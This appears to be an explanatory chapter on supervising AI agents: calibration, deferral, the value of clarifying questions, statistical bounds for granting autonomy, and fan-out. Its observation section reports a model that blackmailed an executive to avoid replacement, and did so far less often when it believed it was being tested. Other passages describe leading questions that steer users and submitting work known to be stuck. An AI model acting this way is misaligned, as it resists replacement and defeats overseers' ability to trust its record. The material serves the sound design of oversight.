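Measurements of real agents show large errors in confidence, nearly all of them overconfidence. Halfway through the long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents reported an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. The calibration error was 0.46, almost exactly the gap between those figures, so the agents were overconfident at practically every confidence level. The error fell to 0.34 by the last step, but stopping to ask at that point saves little work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026)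 found agents that predicted 77% success but succeeded 22% of the time. Forecasts made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, and telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

Researchers can also predict an agent's success without relying on its stated confidence. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the internal activity of three fairly small open models to predict success, and did so better than methods based on the text the models produced. This requires access to a model's internals, which a company that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

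### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns every refusal the same penalty, which in effect assumes that whoever takes over the case always does equally well. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped this assumption and called the result learning to defer. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the human's expected loss never varies. Suppose a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. Under Chow's rule, it passes those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

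Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, say that a model should defer on a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Their method trains the model and its deferral rule together, using examples of the expert's past decisions, so that the model can concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong.

When interruptions cost money, the agent should defer if

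(*h* − *a*) × *L* > *c*,

where *h* and *a* are the engineer's and the agent's chances of being right, *L* is the loss from a wrong decision and *c* is the cost of interrupting her. Take a loss of $500 and an interruption that costs $10. If the fault is in payment code that she wrote, she might be right 95% of the time and the agent 85%, so deferring saves $50 for $10. If it concerns an unfamiliar database command that she judges correctly only 70% of the time, deferring makes things worse. If 85% isn't good enough for that command either, the agent shouldn't run it at all.

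Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and people with that catch rate are rarely worth deferring to about whether a command is dangerous. They are much better judges of what they want. Learning to defer also requires records of the particular person's decisions alongside the right answers, which few companies have for an agent's actions. One way to collect these records would be to plant test commands.

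### What one question is worth

Suppose the engineer writes, "Undo Thursday's change to the checkout page." On Thursday her team released the faulty memory change together with a new box for discount codes. The agent estimates a 70% chance that she means the whole release and a 30% chance that she means only the faulty change. A wrong guess would cost $60 in repeated work, and a question would cost $3.

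Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compute the worth of a question as the expected value of acting after the answer, minus the value of acting now. If the agent acts now on the likelier reading, its expected cost is 0.3 × $60 = $18. Once it has her answer, that cost is zero. The question is therefore worth $18, or $15 after paying for the interruption. In general, with probability *p* for the likelier reading and a redo cost *R*, the agent should ask when

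(1 − *p*) × *R* > *c*.

In this case, the agent should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. This is Chow's rule again, with the interruption as the loss from refusing and the repeated work as the loss from an error.

The two mistakes seldom cost the same, though. Wrongly removing the discount box may lead customers with codes to abandon $200 of orders, while wrongly leaving it means spending $10 to remove it later.

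| Agent's choice | She meant the whole release (70%) | She meant only the faulty change (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the whole release | $0 | $200 | $60 |
| Undo only the faulty change | $10 | $0 | $7 |
| Ask first | $3 | $3 | $3 |

The agent is as uncertain as before, but the question is now worth only $7, because guessing that it should undo only the faulty change has a low expected cost. A fixed confidence threshold would treat the two situations alike. In tests that included guessing games, medical diagnosis and flight booking, Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

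Sometimes the agent should act and let the user correct it. If the engineer would notice the discount box at once and could have it removed for $2, the cautious guess would cost $1.40 on average, less than asking the question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in the calculation. In a household planning test with simulated users, its agent satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Both methods rely on a language model to supply the probabilities, so the agent will undervalue its questions if that model is overconfident.

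A question also loses value as the work proceeds, because the answer can't save work that the agent has already done on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this by withholding part of the instructions and supplying it at set points. In one group of tasks, agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work solved 78% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, nearly as many as with full instructions. That fell to 50% when they learned it after 30% of the work, and to 39% after 70%, no better than if they never learned it. When the missing detail was a data source, supplying it could wait until about halfway. These groups had only 5 to 28 cases each. In 300 other sessions, where agents chose when to ask, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, while Gemini 3 Flash never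 asked.

### Testing whether agents ask

The most direct test hides several facts in each task and checks whether the agent asks for them. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 such tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each task leaves out three to five facts, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Most of these gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who answers only questions about the missing facts. By design, agents solved at most 5% of the tasks without that colleague.

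The needless share below is the share of questions that concerned none of the gaps, and the missed share is the share of gaps the agent never resolved. A task counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model and domain | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Needless questions | Missed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 46% | 39% |
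| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 64% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 5% | 45% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 9% | 74% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 85% | 5% | 53% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67% | 1% | 48% | 73% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67% | 2% | 44% | 77% |

An agent must resolve every gap to solve a task. If Claude Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. That is close to its actual three-attempt success rate of 39%, so missed questions can explain most of its failures on the database tasks.

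Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores are unlabeled but appear to be percentages of tasks solved. They don't show whether the newer models also ask fewer needless questions.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from existing tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, then ran agents on them to see which omissions mattered. Asking a simulated user who knew the missing facts led to large gains on 100 tool-use tasks, again counting the best of three attempts. For runs in which the agent asked a question, a language model also judged whether it asked too many or too few.

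| Model | Runs with a question | Solved without asking | Solved with asking | Too many questions | Too few questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 22% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 38% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 8% | 31% |

The last column understates the problem because it leaves out runs in which the agent asked nothing. Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing in half of its runs. GPT-5.2 gained slightly more than Claude Opus 4.5 but interrupted its user more often. On software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and its solve rate rose from 69% to 91%.

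A short note in the instructions can change how readily an agent asks questions. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions instead of 186, and its gain in completed steps fell from 23 to 17 percentage points. When they told it that the user was waiting to help and that it should not guess, it asked 266 questions, but the gain rose only to 26 points. An engineer who tells her agent not to interrupt her should expect fewer questions and more wrong guesses.

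Agents are worst at asking about rules. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models through four harnesses on 48 tasks, including versions in which the goal, context or constraints were missing or ambiguous. Agents asked questions in only about 14% of runs on these incomplete versions. Nobody answered the questions, so the researchers estimated the gain from asking by substituting the results the same agent achieved with full instructions. This method doesn't separate useful questions from needless ones.

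When the goal was missing, agents completed 14% of the tasks, and their questions would have raised the share completed within the rules from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, agents completed 78%, about as many as with full instructions, but every completed task broke a rule that the agent hadn't seen. The estimated gain from their questions was 3 percentage points, which implies that they asked in roughly one run in 25. A missing rule doesn't stop the work as a missing goal does, so the agent has no obvious reason to ask about it. This is another reason for the engineer to state limits at the start.

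### Confident mistakes and bad questions

A confidence threshold fails when the agent is confidently wrong. In HiL-Bench, the GPT models' reasoning failures on database tasks were mostly false beliefs, and the chance to ask a colleague barely changed this because the models rarely noticed that anything was missing. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions when they put more effort into it. For actions that could do serious damage, it's safer to require approval regardless of the agent's confidence.

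Training can also discourage agents from asking questions. Suppose an agent earns one point for a correct result and nothing otherwise, and nobody is available to answer its questions during training. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while stopping to ask earns nothing. Trinh and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks for giving a lucky guess the same score as an answer the agent checked.

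They trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, with a different reward. Each question about a real gap earned 0.3 points, each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1, and a final bonus grew with the share of gaps the agent had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. But these rewards also imply a threshold. Even without the final bonus, a question raises the expected reward whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, so the agent can ask almost three needless questions for each useful one and still gain points. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) instead limits the number of questions and penalizes avoidable ones more heavily.

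If training punishes unapproved mistakes more than approved ones, an agent might also learn to ask questions that only shift responsibility. Suppose the engineer has told it to restart the service, and it asks, "Shall I restart the service now?" According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no value as information if no answer would change what the agent believes, what it has permission to do or which action is best. A request for permission that the agent lacks does have value, but asking her to confirm an instruction she has just given usually doesn't. Since users approve nearly every prompt, her "yes" makes the restart hardly any safer, though it does create a record that she approved it. None of the three benchmarks counts these questions separately, so it isn't clear how common they are.

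A question can also steer the user towards the answer the agent prefers. The agent might write, "Undoing the whole release is the quickest way to fix this for customers. Shall I go ahead?" This is accurate, but it doesn't mention the discount box or the option of undoing only the faulty change. In the earlier example, there was a 30% chance that the engineer wanted only the faulty change undone. If the wording leads her to agree to the full reversal in half of those cases, the expected cost is $3 + 0.15 × $200 = $33. If the agent had undone only the faulty change without asking, the expected cost would have been $7. The engineer can tell the agent to list each option and its consequences without recommending one, but she then loses its advice when it knows better than she does.

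## Loosening supervision on the strength of a track record

If the engineer has approved 300 of her agent's releases and none of them caused trouble, she may reasonably wonder why it still asks for approval. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) addresses this with graduated autonomy. An agent starts with approval requirements, and people can relax them if it demonstrates reliability. The paper advises developers to base these decisions on performance data, and adds that regulation still lags behind this way of granting autonomy.

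Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, divide the path to autonomy into four stages. An agent first only recommends, then shares planning and work with people, then carries out limited tasks under review, and finally works on its own within set policies while people audit its records. They want each step to depend on "demonstrated reliability, alignment, and operational safety rather than assumptions of readiness". A company following this advice still has to decide how much reliability is enough and how many actions are needed to demonstrate it.

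Medical schools have faced a similar problem. *Entrustability of professional activities and competency-based training* (Ten Cate, 2005) proposed that supervisors decide separately, for each piece of professional work, whether a trainee is ready to do it with less supervision. Later versions have five levels: watching, acting with a supervisor present, acting with a supervisor on call, acting alone, and supervising others. A trainee might deliver babies alone but still need a senior colleague in the room for a caesarean.

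An engineer can grant permissions to an agent piecemeal, as a medical supervisor does with a trainee, but has to rely more heavily on the count of successes. The supervisor can also question the trainee about a decision and see whether he calls for help when a case is beyond his ability. The trainee is still the same person after she approves him, whereas a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight.

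### What a clean record proves

Suppose every action of a certain type has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance of *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A record of 300 actions with no failures supports a failure rate of at most 1%, and it takes 30,000 such actions to support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. If there is one failure in *n* actions, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two failures it rises to about 6.3/*n*.

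A Bayesian calculation gives an estimate as well as a bound. It starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before any evidence came in. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the average estimate after *k* failures in *n* actions is

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Two failures in 500 actions give an estimated failure rate of 3/502, or 0.6%. The 95% upper bound is about 1.25%, nearly the same as the earlier formula gives. The uniform prior is pessimistic because it implies an expected failure rate of 50% for an untested agent. If the engineer also trusts the record of a very similar agent, with 2 failures in 1,000 actions, she can add it to the count, and the estimate falls to 5/1,502, or 0.33%.

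Both calculations assume independent actions, but an agent's mistakes tend to come in runs, and so do its successes. If it reads a configuration file correctly, the next ten successes add little information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allow for this when they analyse AI systems' repeated attempts at software tasks. Their preferred model treats attempts by one system at one task as correlated. For records in groups of *m* actions with correlation ρ, a common rough correction replaces *n* with

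*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If 300 actions came from 30 jobs of ten actions each, and the correlation within a job is 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as 55 independent actions. The bound is then 5.5% instead of 1%.

### Checking after every action

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the engineer fixed the number of actions beforehand. In practice she would probably check the record after every action and loosen supervision as soon as the bound dropped below 1%, which gives a bad agent many chances to pass. An agent whose true failure rate is exactly 1%, just too high to qualify, has a 5% chance of passing at 299 actions with no failures. If it fails, it can still pass later, at about 473 actions with one failure or about 628 with two. Its chance of having passed at some point reaches about 12% by some 900 actions and keeps growing for as long as she keeps checking.

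A sequential test, developed by Abraham Wald in the 1940s, lets her check the record as often as she likes. She chooses an unacceptable failure rate, here 1%, and a good one, say 0.1%. She then keeps a score, starting at 1, that measures how much better the good rate explains the record than the unacceptable rate does.

1. After each clean action, she multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
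2. After each failure, she multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
3. When the score reaches 20, she loosens supervision.

If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An agent with no failures passes after 332 actions, only 33 more than the fixed test requires, even though the score can be checked at any time. Each failure adds about 254 actions to the number needed to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 72% chance of passing without a single failure.

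### A rule for promotion and demotion

A failure rate of 1% may be fine for one type of action and reckless for another. To set the limit, a company can decide how much harm it will accept from each type per day. If *u* is the upper bound on the failure rate, *L* the loss from a failure, *V* the number of actions per day and *B* the harm budget, the agent may act without approval when

*u* × *L* × *V* ≤ *B*.

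Suppose the checkout agent makes 50 small releases a day and a bad one costs $200. If at most 1% of releases are bad, the expected harm is at most 1% × $200 × 50 = $100 a day, so the agent qualifies if the budget is $100. The budget only caps the harm, and the expected-cost rule still determines whether an approval prompt is worthwhile.

For a clean record, *u* is 3/*n*, so the agent needs 3*LV*/*B* clean actions. At *V* actions per day, that takes

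3*L*/*B* days.

The volume cancels out. An agent that acts more often builds its record faster, but it could also do more harm, so it needs a longer record. With a budget of $100 a day for each type of action, the results look like this:

| Type of action | Actions per day | Loss per failure | Clean actions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a help page | 50 | $20 | 30 | Under a day |
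| Make a small release | 50 | $200 | 300 | 6 days |
| Change the database's structure | 5 | $10,000 | 1,500 | 300 days |
| Delete old customer records | 1 | $1,000,000 | 30,000 | 82 years |

The sequential test raises these figures somewhat. Any action the engineer refused because it would have done harm must count as a failure, since otherwise an agent could have a perfect record only because she caught its mistakes.

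Demotion should need less evidence than promotion, because failing to demote a bad agent soon costs more than wrongly demoting a good one. Wrongly demoting a good agent means showing the engineer another 332 prompts, which cost $332 at a dollar each. An agent that has started to fail 5% of the time costs $500 a day. The company could therefore require approval again after the second failure in any run of 100 actions.

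| True failure rate | Average number of actions before demotion | At 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11,600 | 232 days |
| 1% | 260 | 5 days |
| 5% | 40 | Under a day |

A good agent would thus lose its autonomy by chance about once every eight months, while a badly deteriorating one would do about $400 of damage before losing it. For expensive actions, a single failure should be enough to revoke autonomy. The rule also has to track each type of action separately, so that a thousand good edits to help pages can't outweigh two bad changes to the database.

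### Rare disasters

Real safety requirements can imply even longer tests than the 82 years in the table. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*, examined the requirement that critical aircraft software fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* bound, that would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They also showed that if all we know about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for the same time again. With the uniform prior, the engineer's 300 clean releases likewise give a 50% chance that the next 300 will all be clean.

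Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. On American roads, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

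A software company can collect evidence faster than one shop. If 100 shops used the same agent and shared their logs, they would have data on 30,000 deletions in 300 days. This works only if the shops are alike, and a flaw in the agent could hit all of them in the same week. Near misses, such as a deletion of the wrong records that a sandbox blocked, also help. They are more common than disasters, so a company can measure their rate, but it has to guess what share would have ended badly.

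Reducing the possible loss is usually easier. If the company delays every deletion by a week and someone can cancel it during that time, the cost of a wrong deletion might fall from $1,000,000 to $500, and the agent would qualify after 15 days. This holds only if the delay works and the agent cannot remove it.

### Failures that nobody notices

All of these calculations count only known failures. If people notice a share *r* of them, a record that looks clean supports a bound of

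3/(*rn*).

Suppose the only check on the agent is a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. Then 300 apparently clean actions support a failure rate of at most 7.4%, and the possible harm from small releases rises from $100 to $735 a day. She would need about 2,200 such actions to support a failure rate of at most 1%. Many failures do show up later, when customers complain or a page slows down, so the share that gets caught may be higher than 13.6%. But participants in the web-browsing study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues mostly got wrong answers, even though they could watch the agent work.

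Companies may also lose track of how well they are detecting failures. Leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight. If the reviewing AI and the agent share a blind spot, the log will contain the fewest failures in the cases where both are wrong.

Auditing a random sample of actions makes the record more trustworthy. If an auditor examines 300 of the last 3,000 releases closely enough to find any fault, and finds none, the 1% bound holds for all 3,000, even if the original reviewers were careless. At $10 per release, the audit costs $3,000. The sample must be random because people who choose what to audit tend to look where they already expect trouble.

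### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

An agent's track record supports predictions only about similar work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform inside the company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that these agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a finished model.

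Suppose 90% of a team's work consists of such checks and the other 10% is inference tasks. The agent succeeds about 74% of the time overall. If the work later shifts to an even split between the two, the success rate falls to 52%, although the agent hasn't changed. The team could have predicted the drop by keeping a separate record for each kind of task. Separate records are harder to keep, because each new category starts with no evidence, and a team can always divide its work more finely. "Database changes" may be one category or five, depending on whether adding an index and renaming a column can fail for the same reasons.

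Benchmarks can't replace a company's own record either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

### METR's time horizon

A team that gives an agent a new kind of job has no track record to consult, but it can use general measures of what agents can do. The best known comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, regardless of how long the AI takes.

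Nguyen and Fithian explain how METR arrived at these figures for its set of 228 software tasks. Engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each task, and METR averaged the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's value. An AI then attempted each task several times, and a program scored the results. The original method assumes that the log-odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

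log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*),

where *t* is the human time, α reflects the AI's ability and β says how quickly success declines with each doubling of length. The horizon at any success rate is the value of *t* at which the curve passes through that rate.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

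The horizon gives an engineer a useful first guess at how much autonomy to allow an agent. If an agent succeeds at two-hour tasks only half the time, she shouldn't leave it unsupervised on a two-day job. She can also use the horizon to compare new models before she has any record of them.

METR's time horizon is much less informative about reliability. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success but only 63 minutes at 80%. If the straight-line formula held up to 99%, the horizon there would be about nine seconds. It probably doesn't hold that far, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steeply again for longer ones. But the rule for small releases requires 99% success, and METR's headline number is the task length at which an agent fails half the time.

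Estimates of long horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Engineers need the horizon of a specific model, but any single estimate is therefore less dependable than the trend.

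Ordinary work may be harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons that forecasters extrapolated from benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the 26.7 hours come from a general index of capabilities rather than METR's own tests. Still, METR's update found weaker results where success is harder to check. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

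Finally, an agent can complete a task and still cause harm. A successful repair of the checkout page might leave customer data in a public log, and a failed attempt on METR's tests might be a harmless wrong answer. The horizon doesn't estimate *L*, so it can't replace a record of harm.

### Records earned under supervision

An agent's success under supervision may be partly due to the supervisor, who supplies missing facts, rejects bad plans early and stops errors before later actions depend on them. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of database tasks when it had full information but only 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. A team that always supplies the missing information beforehand will record a success rate of something like 91%, but the rate may fall toward 39% if the team stops reading the agent's plans.

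Supervision can also fade before anyone decides to loosen it. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview that greater autonomy makes casual oversight harder and gives users an incentive to provide less. Experienced users also auto-approve actions more often. Review may therefore go from careful to minimal over the course of a track record without the log showing the change.

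The engineer can test the difference. She lets a random tenth of the small releases go ahead without a prompt and checks all of those afterwards. At five unprompted releases a day, reaching 300 clean ones takes 60 days instead of six. If the agent fails 5% of the time without her, the trial costs about $50 a day, compared with $500 if she had removed every prompt at once. To learn what happens when nobody corrects a misunderstanding, she should leave whole jobs unsupervised, chosen at random, because a single unsupervised action in a supervised job still benefits from her earlier corrections.

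### Model updates

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra notes, and METR's estimate of the model's time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve. Opus 4.5's track record doesn't become valid for Opus 4.6 just because the new version is clearly more capable. When Yang and colleagues put a stronger model in Claude Code's automated reviewer, its false alarms rose almost sixfold. The reviewer isn't an agent, but the result shows how much a better model can change behaviour in the same software. New instructions or a new tool could also change an agent's behaviour, even if the model stays the same.

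The cautious policy is to restart the track record after each update. If updates arrive every 75 days and a clean record takes 3*L*/*B* days, then with a budget of $100 no action that could cost more than $2,500 would ever qualify. The database changes in the earlier table, which need 300 days, would always require approval.

A less strict policy gives the old version's record partial weight. Suppose the old version failed once in 3,000 actions and the new one has taken 100 without a failure.

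| Weight of the old record | Estimated failure rate of the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.27% |
| 0% | 0.98% |

The estimates differ by a factor of fifteen, and the team can't tell from the data which weight is right. It could learn more by replaying several hundred old jobs on a test copy of the shop before switching versions. Deciding when to restart the count is even harder for agents that change themselves as they work. Bengio and colleagues describe such agents as a moving target with continuously shifting properties.

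### Behaviour under observation

Replayed jobs are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in a test as in real work. Bengio and colleagues list evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, among the tendencies that now make safety testing difficult. A model that recognises a test could hide harmful abilities or goals.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed him in 55.1% of cases when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it stated that it was being evaluated. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else may have influenced both the belief and the behaviour. The scenario was also far from ordinary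 software work. Even so, a gap that size would make an agent's record under supervision a poor guide to how it would behave without it. If an agent failed 0.1% of the time when it believed someone was watching and 5% otherwise, a million watched actions would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.1% rate.

The engineer can make observation harder to detect by keeping the same logs for every job and choosing which jobs to audit only after they finish. An agent that behaves well to avoid being caught would then have a reason to behave well all the time. That reason disappears for an action whose damage is complete before anyone looks, such as sending the customer list to a stranger. The engineer should require approval for such actions or prohibit them, however good the agent's record is.

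## Supervising many agents at once

Once the engineer's agent is allowed to make small releases without approval, she has time to start a second agent, and then a third. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three of its customers, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to. An engineer may still be able to supervise that many agents in detail, but not hundreds. At that scale, according to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), oversight means deciding which agents deserve scrutiny.

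### Fan-out

Robotics researchers worked out a limit on how many machines one person can run. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich assume that a robot performs worse the longer its operator ignores it. They define *neglect time* as how long the robot works acceptably unattended, and *interaction time* as how long a person needs to put it back on course.

If an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the engineer's attention, it takes up 4 of every 24 minutes, or a sixth of her time. Six such agents take up all of it. In general, an agent with neglect time *N* and interaction time *I* uses *I*/(*N* + *I*) of her attention. The number of agents she can run, called the *fan-out*, is therefore

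(*N* + *I*)/*I* = *N*/*I* + 1.

But before she can help an agent, she has to remember what it was doing. If that takes two minutes, the interaction time is 6 minutes and the fan-out drops to 20/6 + 1, or about 4. Olsen and Goodrich expected interactions to take more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to keep the state of each one in mind. If each of the other agents she runs adds half a minute to the original 4-minute interaction time, she can again manage only about 4 agents.

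Most of an interaction is thinking, which is hard to time. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* therefore measured how many robots people could keep active and for how long, then used the equation to calculate the interaction effort. An engineer could do the same with her agents. If they work for 20 minutes at a stretch and she can keep only three going, each interaction takes her about 10 minutes, including the thinking.

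Longer unattended runs do not raise the fan-out as much as the formula implies. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If neglect time rose from 20 minutes to 180 and each interaction still took 4 minutes, one person could run 46 agents. But neglect time ends when an agent's work stops being acceptable, and the agent can go on working long after that without being interrupted. Three hours of work also takes longer to review than twenty minutes. If this makes each interaction nine times longer too, the fan-out is still 6.

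### Waiting for the engineer

Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the formula assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator attends to one robot after another and there are no false alarms. Real agents stop at irregular moments, so two may need the engineer at once and then none for a quarter of an hour.

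Queueing theory can estimate the delay. Suppose the 20 and 4 minutes are averages, the actual times vary randomly (following exponential distributions), and she helps one agent at a time in order of arrival.

| Agents | Working, on average | Average wait before she responds | Share of her time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.7 min | 32% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.6 min | 60% |
| 6 | 4.0 | 5.7 min | 81% |
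| 8 | 4.6 | 10.4 min | 93% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 16.8 min | 98% |

With six agents and perfect timing, five would work while the supervisor attended to the sixth. With irregular timing, only four work. Going from six agents to ten adds less than one working agent and triples the wait for the supervisor's attention. Olsen and Goodrich described the same plateau and proposed finding the fan-out by adding robots until performance stops improving.

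A single problem may also leave several agents needing help at once. If the test server fails and all six stop together, the last one to get help waits 20 minutes, even if the engineer never pauses. The average wait in the table does not apply in this case, because it assumes that the agents run into trouble independently.

When several agents are waiting for answers from the same person, somebody has to decide which one she should answer first. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give the example of two coding agents. One is preparing a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Suppose each answer takes 4 minutes, and delay costs $1 a minute for the report and $10 a minute for the checkout. Answering the checkout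 question first costs $40 + $8 = $48 in delay, while answering the report question first costs $4 + $80 = $84.

Agents give their supervisor little help in judging which requests are urgent. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares them to children who ask for help with "the same level of concern" whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger.

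Ranking questions by how much harm a delay would do works when the agents can only wait for answers. Usually they can also continue with a part of the job that doesn't depend on the answer, or search old records for it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the answer is less likely to be in the records, so a second search has a 21% chance. If that fails too, a third has a 14% chance. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

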